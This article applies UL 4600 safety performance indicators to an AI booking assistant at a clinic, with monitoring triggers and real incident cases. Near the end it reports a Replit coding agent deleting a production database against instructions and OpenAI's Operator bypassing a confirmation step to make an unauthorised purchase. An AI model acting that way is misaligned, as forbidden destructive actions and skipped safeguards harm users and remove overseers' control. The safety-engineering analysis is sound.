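UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to monitor "safety performance indicators" throughout a product's life. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A smooth ride matters to a car's passengers, but it is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. The nurse's response time is an indicator if the safety case claims that a nurse answers urgent messages within 15 minutes. The number of minutes the assistant saves each day is not an indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

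*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching indicators to assumptions as well as claims. The clinic's list could look like the one below. Each assumption has an owner, because a warning sent to everyone may go unanswered.

| Assumption | Owner | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions and filter are the versions that passed testing | The developer's release manager | Version identifiers and nightly test results | Any change |
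| The assistant cannot send messages or change the calendar | The developer's security engineer | Monthly attempts to do both with the assistant's credentials | Any success |
| Patients send about 1,000 urgent messages a year | The clinic's lead doctor | Urgent messages confirmed by the nurse | More than 120 in a month |
| A nurse answers diverted messages within 15 minutes | The head nurse | Waiting time for each diverted message | More than one in 20 waits longer |
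| The receptionist misses about 30% of dangerous drafts | The practice manager | Planted errors that the receptionist approves | 22 or more out of 50 in a quarter |

None of these indicators counts injured patients, because serious harm at a single clinic should be too rare to give a useful warning. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which record events such as accidents, from leading indicators, which warn before serious losses occur. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

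If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim attached to it is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, the nurse may answer every diverted message within ten minutes while the filter diverts fewer of the urgent ones. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a patient is harmed before any indicator crosses its threshold, the clinic was measuring the wrong things.

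Lee and colleagues describe "dynamic safety cases", in which software links claims to live measurements and helps developers revise the case. At the clinic, after a bad result on the planted errors, the software could automatically mark the rate claim as unsupported, along with the low-stakes claim that depends on it, so nobody would have to remember which conclusion rested on which test. But the software could not warn the clinic about a hazard missing from the log, because no indicator would measure it.

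How often to check depends on how quickly harm would build up. If the receptionist began to miss 70% of dangerous drafts, the design with an independent filter would lead to 0.014 serious harms a year, so taking three months to notice would lead to about 0.0035 harms. If the filter stopped working and the assistant went on drafting, the rate would be 0.6 a year, and the clinic would use up its annual allowance in about six days. Quarterly tests are therefore enough for the receptionist, but software should check the filter continuously.

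### Three triggers for the booking assistant

*REFINE* (2026) describes an AI system that closes false alarms for a company's security team, with two rules for when to revise it. If a sampled check finds even one closed alert that needed a person's attention, revision starts at once. It also starts if accuracy falls significantly, for example by more than two standard deviations from its recent average. The clinic can use rules of both kinds, and needs another for planned changes:

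1. **A component or the scope changes.** If anyone changes the model, instructions, filter, permissions or group of patients, the assistant stops drafting. It starts again when the release manager has rerun the tests and a clinician has read every message whose outcome changed.
2. **The receptionist approves too many planted errors.** If the receptionist approves 22 or more of the 50 dangerous drafts planted in a quarter, the practice manager assigns a second reader and repeats the test within a month. If the result is no better, the assistant stops handling free text.
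3. **A dangerous reply reaches a patient.** If anyone finds that the clinic answered an urgent message with a routine draft, the practice manager switches off drafting the same day and withdraws the low-stakes claim until the developer has found the cause.

A receptionist who misses 30% of errors would approve 15 on average. The threshold of 22 is about two standard deviations higher, so this receptionist would reach it by chance about once in 40 quarters. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the most that the design with an independent filter can tolerate, the receptionist would reach the threshold in about five out of six quarters.

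One dangerous reply can justify switching off drafting because the clinic's safety case allows for so few. *A More Precise Definition* notes that if a safety case allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for. At the clinic, if the filter and the assistant fail independently, a dangerous reply goes out 0.06 times a year, or about once in 17 years. If their failures overlap as in the earlier example, it happens 0.6 times a year. The chance of at least one in the first year is 6% with independent failures and 45% with overlapping ones. If one does go out that year, a reviewer who had thought the two equally likely should be about 89% sure that the failures overlap.

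A developer with 1,000 clinics has to look at the rate instead, because it should expect about five dangerous replies a month even when failures are independent. Ten or more would occur by chance in about 3% of months. If a clinic has switched off drafting, the developer can tell it whether its case fits the expected rate or is part of a trend.

Stopping can mean restricting the product rather than withdrawing it entirely. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds to grounding the entire fleet. The clinic could keep the assistant for dates and send everything patients type to staff.

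### Counting uses as well as incidents

An incident report is much more useful when the developer knows how often people used the system. Suppose two versions of the assistant have each misread six urgent messages. If the first version received 300 such messages and the second 600, their error rates are 2% and 1%. Pan and colleagues call the amount of use "exposure" and suggest measuring it for AI agents in hours of work or number of actions. The clinic should count the urgent messages each version receives.

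Staff should also report dangerous drafts that the receptionist catches. If the receptionist misses 30% of dangerous drafts, reporting the other 70% as well more than triples the number of cases the developer can learn from. The developer may also find a shared weakness before a patient receives a dangerous reply. Staff will report caught drafts only if the clinic doesn't use the reports to blame whoever was on duty.

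### Assumptions that broke in real systems

The developers of the following systems may have reasoned differently, so the assumptions named here are inferences from what went wrong.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The assumption that customers would act as a barrier by checking the chatbot's answers had failed.

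New York City relied on its users in a similar way. In 2023 it launched a chatbot to help business owners follow city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when journalists tested the chatbot in 2024, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online and added a more prominent warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). But people who ask about a rule because they don't know it have little basis for recognising a wrong answer.

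In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Auditors later found that it still gave different answers to identical questions, although the city's own report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses. The city took it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports, when a new mayor was looking for savings. A trigger like the clinic's first one would have required new tests before the expansion.

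For Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, the assumption that failed was about where it would be used. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to write notes (IT Brew, 2024). Whisper sometimes invents text, and in one recording it invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) cites a 2024 test on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions (roughly 50 clips) had harmful content, such as made-up violence or false claims of authority.

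The same test found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate could therefore be lower in ordinary consultations and higher for patients who speak haltingly. The figures also cover only the text, so they don't measure how many patients were harmed.

Newer medical note-takers have similar problems. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found that AI tools had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven such tools were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a test of three commercial tools on 142 consultations. In one simulated consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose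 a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as fitted. The tools depend on clinicians to correct such errors before they enter the record.

That check failed in another case from 2026. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and later found a false statement about taking psychedelic mushrooms in a medical letter. Patients at the clinic may also be the first to notice a bad reply, so each message should include instructions for reporting one.

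Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is an example of failed review outside medicine. According to Pan and colleagues, it cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Someone could have found these errors by looking up each reference before publication, but the assumption that somebody had done so was false.

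In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database, although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues mention this case alongside one in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user confirmation step and made an unauthorised purchase. An account without permission to delete the database would have been a barrier, but an instruction is not, because the model can fail to follow it.

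| System | Assumption that broke | Confirmed harm | Serious by the threshold used here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Customers check its answers against another page | C$650.88 | No |
| New York City's chatbot | A disclaimer stops people from acting on wrong advice | Illegal advice, but no documented victim | Not shown; losing a home because of it would be |
| Whisper in medical notes | Users keep the model out of important decisions | Invented text, but no documented injury | Not shown; an injury from a wrong treatment could be |
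| AI note-takers in England | Clinicians correct errors before they enter the record | Wrong drugs and diagnoses in records | Not shown, for the same reason |
| The letter about mushrooms | The doctor notices an invented fact | A false statement about one patient | No, if the doctor corrected it before anyone relied on it |
| Deloitte's report | Somebody checks the references | A partly refunded fee | No |
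| Replit's coding agent | The agent obeys an instruction | A deleted database | Yes, if nobody could restore the data |

### Why incident reports give a distorted picture

Serious harm from AI mistakes may be more common than it appears from the table, because these cases became known only when somebody had a reason to pursue them. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and went to a tribunal over C$880, when most customers would probably have given up. The patient with the false drug history happened to read her letter. A patient who gets the wrong treatment because of an invented sentence may never learn where the mistake came from.

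The opposite conclusion is no safer to draw, because harmless deployments leave no record. A single news story about a failure looks the same whether the chatbot has given 10,000 answers or 10 million, but the rate of reported failures differs a thousandfold. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify the causes of failure but do not calculate rates from them, because the reports seldom include how much the system was used.

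Even a count of uses does not help if the developer counts the wrong thing. New York City's technology office said that its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller replied that the office had divided by the number of recorded question-and-answer pairs, and that dividing by the number of questions asked gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 negatively. The comptroller reported this feedback as 71% negative, while the office preferred to report it as about 2% of all responses. The lower figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, but the higher one is also unreliable, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Grading a random sample of the answers would have given a better estimate than either.

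Developers can still use incident reports to look for gaps in their own safety cases. The clinic's developer could check, for each row of the table, which indicator would have given a warning. The monthly attempt to exceed the assistant's permissions would have given one in the Replit case. None of the five indicators would reliably detect an invented sentence in a fluent draft, so the developer should also regularly check a random sample of replies.
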